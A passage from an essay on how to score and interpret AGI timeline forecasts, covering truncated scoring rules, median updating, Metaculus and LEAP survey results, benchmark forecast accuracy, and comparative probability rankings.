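The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up squared errors over all dates, can also stop at the scoring date. If the milestone hasn't arrived by then, the right answer at every date so far is 0, so the score is the accumulated square of the forecaster's curve. If we draw straight lines between the entries in Ana and Ben's table, starting from zero at the end of 2026, Ana scores 0.09 and Ben 0.01 at the end of 2030. Two years later, they score 0.42 and 0.06. Lower is better, so Ben is ahead at both dates. If the milestone had arrived at the end of 2029, the scores at the end of 2030 would be 0.59 for Ana and 0.84 for Ben.

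The total has to stop at the scoring date whether or not the milestone has arrived. *Countdown Regression* (2018) used the full CRPS for events that had happened and the shortened one for events that hadn't, and claimed that this was proper. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* later showed that the combination is not proper.

For example, suppose Ana's forecast is scored at the end of 2030. Under the 2018 rule, her probabilities for 2031 onwards count only if the milestone arrives by the end of 2030, in which case the correct probability for every later date is 1. She would therefore get her best expected score by claiming that if the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2030, it will certainly arrive the next day. Making this claim would improve her expected score by about 0.6 years, counting dates up to 2060, even though she doesn't believe the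 claim.

The quantile score, which penalises a date given for a stated probability, can also be cut off at the scoring date. Jonkers and colleagues treat any later date as if it were the scoring date. At the end of 2030, Ana's and Ben's medians of 2032 and 2040 both have a penalty of zero, because both dates are still in the future. Ana's 10% date of 2028 has a penalty of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and Ben's 10% date of 2030 has none. A person who publishes only a median therefore can't be penalised until that year has passed, which is a good reason to ask for a 10% date too.

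### How waiting moves a median

Forecasters should update on the wait as well. If nothing has arrived by date c, the new probability of arrival by a later date t is

(F(t) − F(c)) ÷ (1 − F(c)).

Suppose Ana learns nothing about AI between now and the end of 2030 except that the milestone hasn't arrived. That rules out the 30% she gave to arrival by then and leaves 70%. Her new median is the date by which half of that 70% falls, which is where her original curve reaches 30 + 35 = 65%. Since 65% is halfway between her 50% for 2032 and her 80% for 2040, her median moves from 2032 to about 2036. Ben's moves from 2040 to about 2042. If the milestone still hasn't arrived by the end of 2040, both will have a median of 2050.

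Ana's median is six years away at the end of 2026, in 2032, and six years away again at the end of 2030. A perfectly consistent forecaster can behave like this for a while, although people who joke that AGI is always the same number of years off usually mean that forecasters keep getting it wrong. If Ana were still saying 2032 at the end of 2030, she would have become more optimistic, and you could reasonably ask her what evidence had persuaded her.

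This doesn't justify postponing a forecast endlessly. Ana's probability of arrival by any fixed date shouldn't change on average. She now gives the milestone a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, her probability for 2032 will fall to 20 ÷ 70, or about 29%, and if it has, that probability will be 100%. Weighted by their 70% and 30% chances, these outcomes average 50%. So her probability will probably fall a little, but it could rise a lot. If a forecaster covers many milestones and their probabilities have only ever fallen, their original forecasts were probably too early.

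A Metaculus question may be a real case of this drift. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) has been open since January 2020. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the median in July 2023 was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020. January 2026 passed without the question resolving. Later medians and quartiles, where available, were as follows.

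| Date of the forecast | 25% quantile | Median | 75% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | December 2025 | October 2027 | March 2032 |
| 18 July 2025 | December 2025 | May 2027 | May 2030 |
| 31 August 2025 | January 2026 | April 2027 | June 2030 |
| 30 October 2025 | | October 2027 | |
| 26 July 2026 | | August 2028 | |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 |

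In the 19 months from July 2023 to February 2025, the median moved 21 months later, which is roughly what Ana's median does in her four years of waiting. Waiting can only push a median later, so both the 25-year drop before July 2023 and the drop on Metaculus between February and July 2025 must have had other causes.

On 31 August 2025 Metaculus users gave a 25% chance to arrival by 9 January 2026. Once that day had passed without arrival, the wait alone should have moved the median to the 62.5% quantile of the August curve. That quantile is around November 2028, about halfway between the August median of April 2027 and the 75% quantile of June 2030. The median in July 2026 was a few months earlier than this, and by October it was more than a year earlier, although the longer wait should have moved it even later. Either new evidence moved the median earlier, or many users had not updated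 their forecasts, or different people were forecasting.

In October 2026, a quarter of the probability on Metaculus was on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of those forecasts were probably out of date. Other users may have thought that an existing system would qualify once somebody tested it, in which case the question could still resolve to a past date. A reader who is sure that the milestone had not arrived by then should discard that quarter, which moves the median from September 2027 to about October 2028.

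### Milestones that need a judge

Giving forecasters credit for "not yet" works only if people agree that the milestone hasn't arrived, and they may not agree when the term is as vague as AGI. After Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, a forecaster with early dates could claim to have won while one with late dates claimed to be ahead, and no scoring rule could settle the dispute.

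One solution is to let a panel decide, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its question about AGI. That gives forecasters an event they can be scored on. But they now have to forecast the panel's opinion as well as the technology:

P(panel says yes) = P(yes if it has arrived) × P(arrived) + P(yes if it has not) × P(not arrived).

Suppose a forecaster gives rapid AI progress a 23% chance, and thinks a panel would recognise it 90% of the time but would also report it 20% of the time when it had not happened. The forecaster should then put the chance of the panel saying yes at 0.9 × 0.23 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 36%. If the panel were wrong only 10% of the time in either case, the chance would still be 28%. When an event is unlikely, a panel has many more opportunities for false alarms than for misses, so its mistakes tend to make a yes more likely than the event itself.

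Delays in ruling on whether the milestone has arrived also affect how strong the evidence is. If Ana and Ben's panel always took two years to reach a ruling, the lack of a ruling at the end of 2030 would show only that the milestone had not arrived by the end of 2028. The evidence would then favor Ben by 1.07 to 1 instead of 1.29 to 1.

### The dispute over "rapid progress"

A question of this kind caused a dispute in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can write prize-winning novels, finish years of research in months or less, and outperform every freelance software engineer. The paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match this scenario.

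But the survey question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario. The institute plans to settle the question by polling the panel, or a similar one, in December 2030. The 23% was therefore the experts' average forecast of a share of votes. Predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't give the candidate's chance of winning, which might be 70% or 95%.

Readers on an online forum spotted the mistake, and one worked through an example. A respondent gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects 49 of a panel's 57 members to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, but only 13 if it isn't. What share of the panel should the respondent forecast will choose "rapid"?

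That depends on the scoring rule. Murphy and colleagues score such answers by squared error, under which the best answer is the mean:

0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3.

That is about 21 panellists, or 37%. Under absolute error the best answer is the median, which is 13 panellists, or 23%, because there is a 77% chance that the number is 13. The forum post's figures of 20 and 11 were arithmetic errors. The median share matches the respondent's 23% credence in rapid progress only by coincidence.

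Working backwards from a share to a probability is just as hard, because the result depends on how the respondent expected the panel to vote. A respondent might have forecast that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid". If they expected 13 of the 57 members (23%) to choose it even without rapid progress, they must have thought rapid progress almost impossible. If they were certain the panel would be unanimous and right, they gave rapid progress a 23% chance. If they expected the panel to split 90 to 10 in favour of the right answer, they gave it about a 16% chance. Nobody asked the respondents how they expected the panel to vote.

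Most participants probably didn't do any of this arithmetic. The description of the scenarios runs to several pages, and one of the superforecasters who took part admitted answering the wrong question. If others wrote down their own probability of rapid progress, the original wording happens to describe their answers correctly. The average combines their answers with those of people who answered the question as written, and there is no way to separate the two.

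By early December 2025, the institute had corrected its text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. That month, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still gave the old reading, that experts saw "only a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

The researchers defended the question on the grounds that people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, and without some way to settle that, nobody could find out whether the experts were good at forecasting it. A poll produces a number on a known date. It also separates a forecaster's own opinion from their forecast of other people's opinions, so a panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still be rewarded for correctly predicting that the others won't. The researchers added that this was one question among many and that the report's main findings did not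 depend on it.

This is a good defence of asking the question, but a share of votes still isn't a probability. The forum critic suggested asking people for three things: their own probability of rapid progress, the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panellists who would choose it if progress really were rapid. The second can be scored in 2030 whatever happens, and the third can be scored if progress turns out to be rapid. Most readers thought they were getting the first, but it can't be scored directly.

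The institute already asks some questions that it doesn't intend to score, including one about how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier inventions. Its 2026 question about AGI is easier to interpret than the one about rapid progress because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, though the answer still depends on what people think of the panel.

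## What the scores so far show

Nobody has a score for an AGI date yet. Forecasters have scores on shorter-range questions, such as how well the best AI system would do on a particular test by the end of the following year. Those scores can help readers decide whose AGI date to believe only if accuracy on the near questions carries over to the distant one.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

In December 2024 the AI Digest began collecting answers to a survey about where AI would stand a year later, and 421 forecasters took part. Epoch AI analysed the results in a joint post with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Five questions covered benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and another covered the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

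| | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
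| Revenue of the three companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The largest miss on a benchmark was for Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low. Some forecasters had expected companies not to publish high Cybench scores, because these would suggest that their models could help with cyberattacks.

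The pooled forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median made after it was about 10% too high. Pooling the two groups' forecasts gave a figure within a point of the result.

The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since the three companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third out of the 421 forecasters, scored her own answers in Planned Obsolescence and found that she had also been much too low on revenue, though somewhat too high on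 benchmarks.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. OpenAI dropped one area during the year and raised its rating in the other three. The median forecasts for those three were 60%, 30% and 65%, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. The group predicted test scores better than it predicted these ratings, though three questions are too few to prove anything.

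Forecasters could add optional 80% intervals, and these were much better than the narrow ranges people usually give. Of the 906 valid intervals across seven questions, about 77% contained the result, ranging from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. The overall figure suggests good calibration, but it depends on only seven outcomes. Also, fewer than 40% of the people who answered each question gave a valid interval, and those who did may have been the more careful forecasters.

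### Why the survey did not separate the timeline camps

The respondents also said when they expected high-level machine intelligence, the same milestone as in the surveys by Grace and colleagues. Those who expected it before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups did about equally well. On the AI research benchmarks, individual accuracy scores ranged from about −6 to 2, with higher scores being better. The mean was −0.014 for people with dates of 2030 or earlier and +0.059 for people with later dates. If the groups were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 39% of the time.

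The comparison covers a narrow range of forecasts. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, so most of the "later" camp had dates in the 2030s. Hardly anyone in the sample had a date near 2050, the median LEAP expert's conditional date for AGI. The survey therefore doesn't show whether people with dates that late would have done worse.

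People can also agree about benchmarks and disagree about AGI, as Epoch AI illustrates with Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil has argued that AGI will take several more decades. Much of their disagreement is about how far rising benchmark scores bring AI towards doing real work, so Erdil could predict every score in the table correctly and still have no reason to change his date.

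More years of data would help a little. The organisers have repeated the exercise for 2026, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds questions about how much AI speeds up work. If the same people answer every year, a small but real difference between the camps might become distinguishable from chance.

### Experts and superforecasters on benchmarks

The Forecasting Research Institute drew on a wider range of opinion in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 experts and superforecasters between June and October 2022. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

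| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts' probabilities for the four results were 2.2 to 3.7 times the superforecasters', and each ratio measures how strongly that result favors the experts. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but this seriously overstates the evidence, because the results are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones. The same advances in language models raised all four scores, so a forecaster who missed those advances was bound to miss several results at once.

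*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar, earlier surprise in benchmark forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, tracked from 2021 to 2023. It reports that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on MATH and other tests, and that the true results fell far out in the upper tails of their distributions.

Nevertheless, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap small enough to be chance. On climate technology, both groups overestimated progress, the experts by more. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024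 was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Different experts answered the AI and climate questions, so this doesn't show that any one person was too optimistic about technology. But it is a reason not to infer from the AI results alone that the group predicting faster progress has better judgement.

A newer set of forecasts may turn out as the 2022 ones did. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked its LEAP panel to forecast the highest figure that METR's 80% time horizon would reach by the end of 2026. This is the length of software task that the best AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

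On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's median forecast was already too low, since the record can't go down, and the experts' was at most 20 minutes above the new record with more than seven months to go, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted. The experts' forecast had implied a doubling roughly every seven months. Kokotajlo estimates that the horizon is now doubling every four months. At that rate, starting from the Mythos reading, it would pass eight hours in late 2026, a level the median expert expected in 2030, and reach about 12 hours by the end of the year. That extrapolates from one reading, and the forecasts aren't due until the year is over.

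Another interim check, *hurtling through 2026*, compares events with a low and a high prediction for each of several abilities. One low-end prediction was that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and in July several systems got full marks on the exam. One high-end prediction was that AI would turn a one-paragraph prompt into an outstanding text adventure game with at least ten hours of play. According to two AI models that the author consulted, this had clearly not happened yet.

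### Comparisons with simple rules

Forecasters can do better than chance and still do worse than a simple rule. The Forecasting Research Institute compared its 2022 participants with two such rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

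The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Benchmark scores can change faster, and anyone who predicted no change on MATH would have been badly wrong. Neither rule is much use for AGI. Predicting no change means predicting that AGI never arrives, and extending a trend gives a date only if you know which trend leads to AGI and how far it has to go.

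Earlier exercises used easier comparisons. In the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, some respondents gave the dates by which they thought AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do each of 32 narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech, folding laundry and writing a bestseller. Levermore (2023) judged that AI had managed 10 of them by early 2023, while the median answers implied about 9. The answers had a Brier score of 0.21.

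Levermore then tested whether the researchers' forecasts were generally too early or too late by stretching every waiting time by a factor of 1.5, then shrinking them by the same factor. Stretching worsened the score to about 0.26 and shrinking worsened it to 0.29, both worse than the 0.25 baseline. So as of early 2023, there was no sign that these researchers were badly biased in either direction.

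But a score of 0.21 is less impressive than the comparison with 0.25 suggests. Someone who knew only that about 31% of the tasks would succeed, and gave every task that probability, would also have scored 0.21 (0.31 × 0.69). The researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first, because the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks at random. But they scored no better than that baseline, either because they were too sure or too doubtful about individual tasks or because of how Levermore rounded their forecasts. If a task had a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, he counted the forecast for 5.5 years as 10%.

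His verdicts on the tasks were also partly subjective, and his 90% interval for the number of tasks AI had managed was 7 to 15. He was writing just before OpenAI released GPT-4, so his verdicts only cover AI up to that point.

Metaculus reviewed its own AI questions after a critic claimed that its users had done little better than chance. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the median user forecast had a Brier score of 0.207. A second forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records and pushes the result towards 0% or 100%, scored 0.182. The critic's worse figure, 0.237, came from a subset of the questions.

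A Brier score of 0.207 is hard to interpret because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can score poorly on uncertain questions. If a forecaster gives events a 40% chance and they happen 40% of the time, the average score is 0.24. Metaculus simulated outcomes for its 64 questions, assuming its users' probabilities were exactly right, and nearly a quarter of the simulations scored worse than 0.207. The result was therefore consistent with good calibration, though 64 questions are too few to establish it.

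On 88 questions with numerical answers, Metaculus measured the squared error across the whole forecast curve. Its users' median forecast scored 0.096 and its weighted forecast 0.103, compared with 0.172 for spreading probability evenly across the range. The users' median improved on the even spread by 44%, compared with 17% on the yes-or-no questions. However, an even spread is easy to beat because it gives the least likely values as much probability as the most likely. Metaculus also included questions about funding, laws and company strategy, and it warned that a good record across all of them doesn't guarantee accuracy on any one question, such as when AGI will arrive.

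### Grading a scenario by its pace

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) uses a different method. It compares the detailed course of events in the project's own scenario, *AI 2027*, with what has happened since, and estimates how fast real events are following it. A pace of 100% means that events are on schedule, and 50% means that they are taking twice as long as in the scenario. The report puts the overall pace in 2025 at about 65%.

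OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading AI company is worth $500 billion by June, but OpenAI didn't reach that value until October. The increase took about six months instead of two, so it happened at roughly a third of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion instead of the predicted $18 billion.

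In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by the overall pace of 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the events to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

These dates depend a lot on how the group averaged its results. It had graded 15 predictions, 7 of them about computing power. Averaging by category, so that computing power didn't dominate, gave paces of 58% to 66%. Treating every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At a pace of 84%, the original year of upheaval would end in mid-2028 instead of mid-2029, without allowing for slower growth. The group had a sensible reason for averaging by category, but it chose that method when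 it already had the results.

The scores also depend on the choice of starting point. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's April 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group originally published, which contained an error. The forecast of how much AI speeds up software research scored poorly because the group had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025. An author at the AI Futures Project acknowledged in a reply to a reader that this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh, since the speed-up had grown significantly during the year.

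A pace is useful for revising a forecast, but it isn't a proper score. The scenario gives no probabilities to score. Unlike a Brier score, a pace also has no best value, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A scenario that was far too fast on half of its measures and far too slow on the other half could come out at exactly 100%. The authors should have expected a figure below 100%, because their medians were later than the dates in the story. A pace of 65% shows that the story ran ahead of events, but not whether the authors' probabilities were any good.

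The estimated pace has also been unstable. By August 2026 the group judged it to be 70–90%. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argued that on one measure reality was five months ahead of the scenario. It relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so the five-month figure is very uncertain.

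The November and February figures aren't directly comparable, because the November one measures only how much AI is speeding up its own development, while the February one averaged several kinds of prediction. But that speedup is what makes 2027 so eventful in the scenario. The average pace over 2025 couldn't show when it would start, and dividing 33 months by 0.65 assumes that real events will keep lagging behind the scenario at the same rate.

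### From short-range accuracy to long-range dates

One argument for trusting accurate short-range forecasters on long-range dates is that good judgement carries over. The 2022 tournament offers some evidence on this, because its participants also estimated the risks facing humanity by 2100. The institute divided them into four groups by short-range accuracy and found no consistent difference between the groups' views of long-range risk, with correlations all close to zero. However, the participants were estimating the risk of catastrophe, not AGI dates, and 38 questions measure a person's accuracy only roughly.

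Even a strong correlation would have shown only what the better short-range forecasters believed about 2100, not whether they were right. Testing whether skill persists over decades requires forecasts from the same people at both ranges, and the outcomes of both. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast AI well in the short term also do so in the long term, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls the extension to long-range questions an open problem.

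Another argument is that if a benchmark measures progress towards the milestone, a surprising result should move everyone's dates, whoever predicted it. The AI Futures Project reasons this way, and in April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because new measurements had persuaded him that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. But he also cut the horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years of human work to one, because a new model had impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project.

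Forecasters can check the doubling time within months, but they can't check the required horizon until AI has replaced the engineers. The required horizon makes a large difference to the forecast date, for example if the 80% horizon doubles every four months from the 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR reported in May 2026.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from May 2026 | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 5.8 | spring 2028 |
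| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | mid-2029 |
| Ten years of work (20,000 hours) | 12.7 | mid-2030 |

Three forecasters with these views would predict the same METR results for the next year and get the same scores, even though their dates span more than two years. The real disagreement is wider. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagree strongly about whether the doublings will speed up. Partly for these reasons, the group has started to use revenue and the speed-up in coding as alternative guides.

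A short-range question helps choose between long-range forecasts only to the extent that those forecasts imply different probabilities for the outcome. Suppose Ana thinks a certain benchmark result is 70% likely by the end of 2027 and Ben thinks it is 60% likely. If it happens, the evidence favours Ana's view by 70 to 60, or 1.17 to 1, which would raise an undecided reader's trust in her from 50% to 54%. If Ben had thought the result only 10% likely, that trust would rise to 88%. Short-range scores would do more to settle arguments about timelines if people chose questions on which the forecasts differ this much and wrote down in advance how each answer would change their dates.

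Lifland and colleagues now all think an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down. Zvi puts the probability a little below 50%. If their probabilities were 60% and 45%, either outcome would favour one side by at most 1.4 to 1. Zvi also warns that when growth is exponential, small changes in its acceleration can greatly change the date of an event, so missing by a year wouldn't prove that either side had misunderstood how AI develops.

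Forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed more sharply about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he affirms it, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1, and most of the disagreement over AGI dates will remain unresolved.

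## Comparisons and rankings instead of numbers

People who won't put a probability on AGI often still make comparisons. They might expect AI to replace programmers before it replaces plumbers, or think that AGI is more likely than not by 2040. Such claims need no numerical probability and can be easy to check. But it is easy to confuse the claim that one milestone will come before another with the claim that the first is more likely than the second to have arrived by a given date.

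### Coming first and being likelier by a date

Suppose milestone X is certain to arrive in 2030, while milestone Y has a 40% chance of arriving in 2028 and a 60% chance of arriving in 2035. X has a 60% chance of arriving first. But Y has a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, while X has none. By the end of 2030, X is certain to have arrived, while the chance for Y is still 40%. A government that can prepare for only one of them by 2028 should prepare for Y, even though X will probably come first.

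A milestone can even be at least as likely as another to have happened by every date and still probably happen second. Here are three equally likely scenarios.

| Scenario | X arrives | Y arrives |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2030 | 2029 |
| Second | 2032 | 2031 |
| Third | 2028 | 2033 |

To work out from two published cumulative curves which milestone is likely to come first, you need to know how their dates depend on each other. Suppose there are three equally likely scenarios: X arrives in 2028 and Y in 2033, Y arrives in 2029 and X in 2030, or Y arrives in 2031 and X in 2032. X's cumulative curve is never below Y's, yet Y comes first in two of the three scenarios. This could happen if Y normally leads to X within a year, but X can also arrive by a shortcut that bypasses Y. If the two dates were independent, the milestone whose curve was never lower would be at least as likely to come first.

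Sometimes the order of two milestones nearly follows from their definitions. An AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks could presumably also replace a company's programmers, so Kokotajlo and Lifland both expect AI to be able to replace the programmers no later than it matches the experts. If they had published only that order in January 2026, readers would not have known that Lifland expected a gap about three times as long as Kokotajlo did.

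### A ranking that fits no probabilities

A person's comparisons of how likely events are should at least be consistent with one another. Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* sets out five axioms that the statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed for such rankings. The rankings use "at least as likely", which allows for ties.

1. Something certain is likelier than something impossible.
2. Every event is at least as likely as something impossible.
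3. If X is at least as likely as Y, and Y at least as likely as Z, then X is at least as likely as Z.
4. Of any two events, at least one is at least as likely as the other.
5. If Z can't happen together with X or with Y, then X is at least as likely as Y exactly when "X or Z" is at least as likely as "Y or Z".

Ana's forecast illustrates the fifth axiom. She thinks the milestone is more likely to arrive in 2029–2030 (20%) than by the end of 2028 (10%). Adding 2031–2032 (20%) to both periods preserves the order, at 40% to 30%. The fourth axiom is the most controversial because it requires people to compare any two events, a requirement discussed in the next section.

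Any ranking based on probabilities satisfies all five axioms. In 1951 de Finetti conjectured the converse, that every ranking that satisfies the axioms fits some set of probabilities. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg disproved this in 1959 with a ranking of events built from five basic outcomes.

To see how their counterexample works, imagine a forecaster who starts with these probabilities for the milestone.

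| | Arrival | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | by the end of 2028 | 7% |
| b | 2029–2030 | 14% |
| c | 2031–2032 | 18% |
| d | 2033–2040 | 25% |
| e | later or never | 36% |

Her figures contain four ties. Outcome d is exactly as likely as "a or c" (25%), "b or c" as "a or d" (32%), "a or e" as "c or d" (43%), and "b or e" as "a, c or d" (50%). Suppose she now forgets the numbers, keeps the rest of her ranking and breaks the ties by intuition:

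- d is likelier than "a or c";
- "b or c" is likelier than "a or d";
- "a or e" is likelier than "c or d";
- "a, c or d" is likelier than "b or e".

If she also makes the matching changes that the fifth axiom requires, such as ranking "b or d" above "a, b or c", her new ranking satisfies all five axioms. But no probabilities fit it. Adding up the first three comparisons gives

a + b + c + d + e > 2a + 2c + 2d,

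where each letter now stands for the probability of that outcome. Subtracting a, c and d from both sides leaves b + e > a + c + d, which contradicts her fourth comparison.

The axioms don't rule out this contradiction because each applies to only a few comparisons at a time. The third links comparisons that share an event, and the fifth links comparisons that differ by the same added outcome, but neither links these four.

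The mathematician Dana Scott closed the gap in 1964 with a stronger axiom that considers whole lists of comparisons. For example, suppose the forecaster holds four betting tickets, on "a or c", "a or d", "c or d" and "b or e", and each pays $100 if its event happens. She thinks each one is less likely to pay than its counterpart, so she should be willing to pay a small fee to swap it. After four swaps she holds tickets on d, "b or c", "a or e" and "a, c or d". Whenever the milestone arrives, the new tickets pay the same total as the old ones would have ($200 under a, c or d, and $100 under b or e), so she has paid four fees and gained nothing.

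Scott's axiom rules out any such series of swaps and, together with the other axioms, guarantees that some set of probabilities fits the ranking. Eva (2023), in *Comparative Learning*, credits the philosopher Thomas Icard with a full argument that people whose comparisons fit no probabilities are open to sure losses.

But the axiom is hard to apply. Suppes (1974), in *The Measurement of Belief*, complains that one has to check lists of every length, and that even fairly small experiments needed a computer. If you divide the future into ten periods, you can form 1,024 events and more than half a million pairs of events. Nobody will compare them all, so a forecaster who avoids numbers can be inconsistent without anyone noticing. Deriving every comparison from one cumulative curve prevents this kind of inconsistency.

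### Getting numbers back

Even a consistent ranking usually fits many different sets of probabilities. Suppose Ana privately gives AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, a 70% chance of arriving in 2029–2040 and a 20% chance of arriving later or never. We know only how she ranks these three periods and their combinations by likelihood. We can tell that she considers the middle period likelier than the other two together, and the late period likelier than the early one. Her chance of arrival by the end of 2028 could then be anything above 0% and below 25%, which is a very wide range for someone deciding whether to start a two-year project.

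Comparing the milestone with events of known probability narrows the range of possible credences. Seven flips of a fair coin can produce 128 equally likely sequences of heads and tails. You can ask Ana whether arrival by the end of 2030 is likelier than getting one of 64 chosen sequences. She says it is less likely, so you ask about 32 sequences, then 48, and so on, halving the remaining range each time. After seven questions, you know that her credence is between 38/128 and 39/128, or 29.7% and 30.5%, even though she has never stated a number.

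The statistician Leonard Savage defended one of his axioms by assuming that people can make such comparisons with a coin they believe to be fair. De Finetti and Bernard Koopman similarly assumed that one can divide the possibilities into any number of equally likely parts. Suppes objects that this is an assumption about a person's surroundings and has nothing to do with rationality, since nobody is irrational for not having a coin. He also finds the comparison unnatural, because a patient deciding whether to have major surgery would get no help from thinking about sequences of coin flips.

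Rationality doesn't require comparing events with coin flips, but such comparisons can still be a useful way to question a forecaster. Ana can probably answer the first two or three questions easily. If she has no idea whether AI's arrival is likelier than getting one of 38 chosen sequences out of the 128 possible in seven flips, the questions have shown that her 30% was more precise than her opinion.

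Choices can also provide information that a ranking lacks. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* proves that, under certain conditions, a person's preferences and comparisons together fit exactly one set of probabilities.

A forecaster can also update a ranking without numbers. Under the rule Eva defends, a forecaster who learns some fact compares two events by considering only the part of each that is consistent with the fact, and keeps the order they had already given those parts. Ben thinks the milestone is as likely to arrive by the end of 2040 as to arrive later or never. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the only part of the first event still possible is arrival in 2031–2040. Ben already thought that less likely than "later or never" (40% against 50%), so he now judges that the milestone will probably not arrive by the end of 2040.

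### Orders that form a circle

Judgements about which milestone comes first can look inconsistent when they aren't. For example, three milestones might have independent dates, with each milestone equally likely to arrive in any of three years.

| Milestone | Possible years | Median |
|---|---|---|
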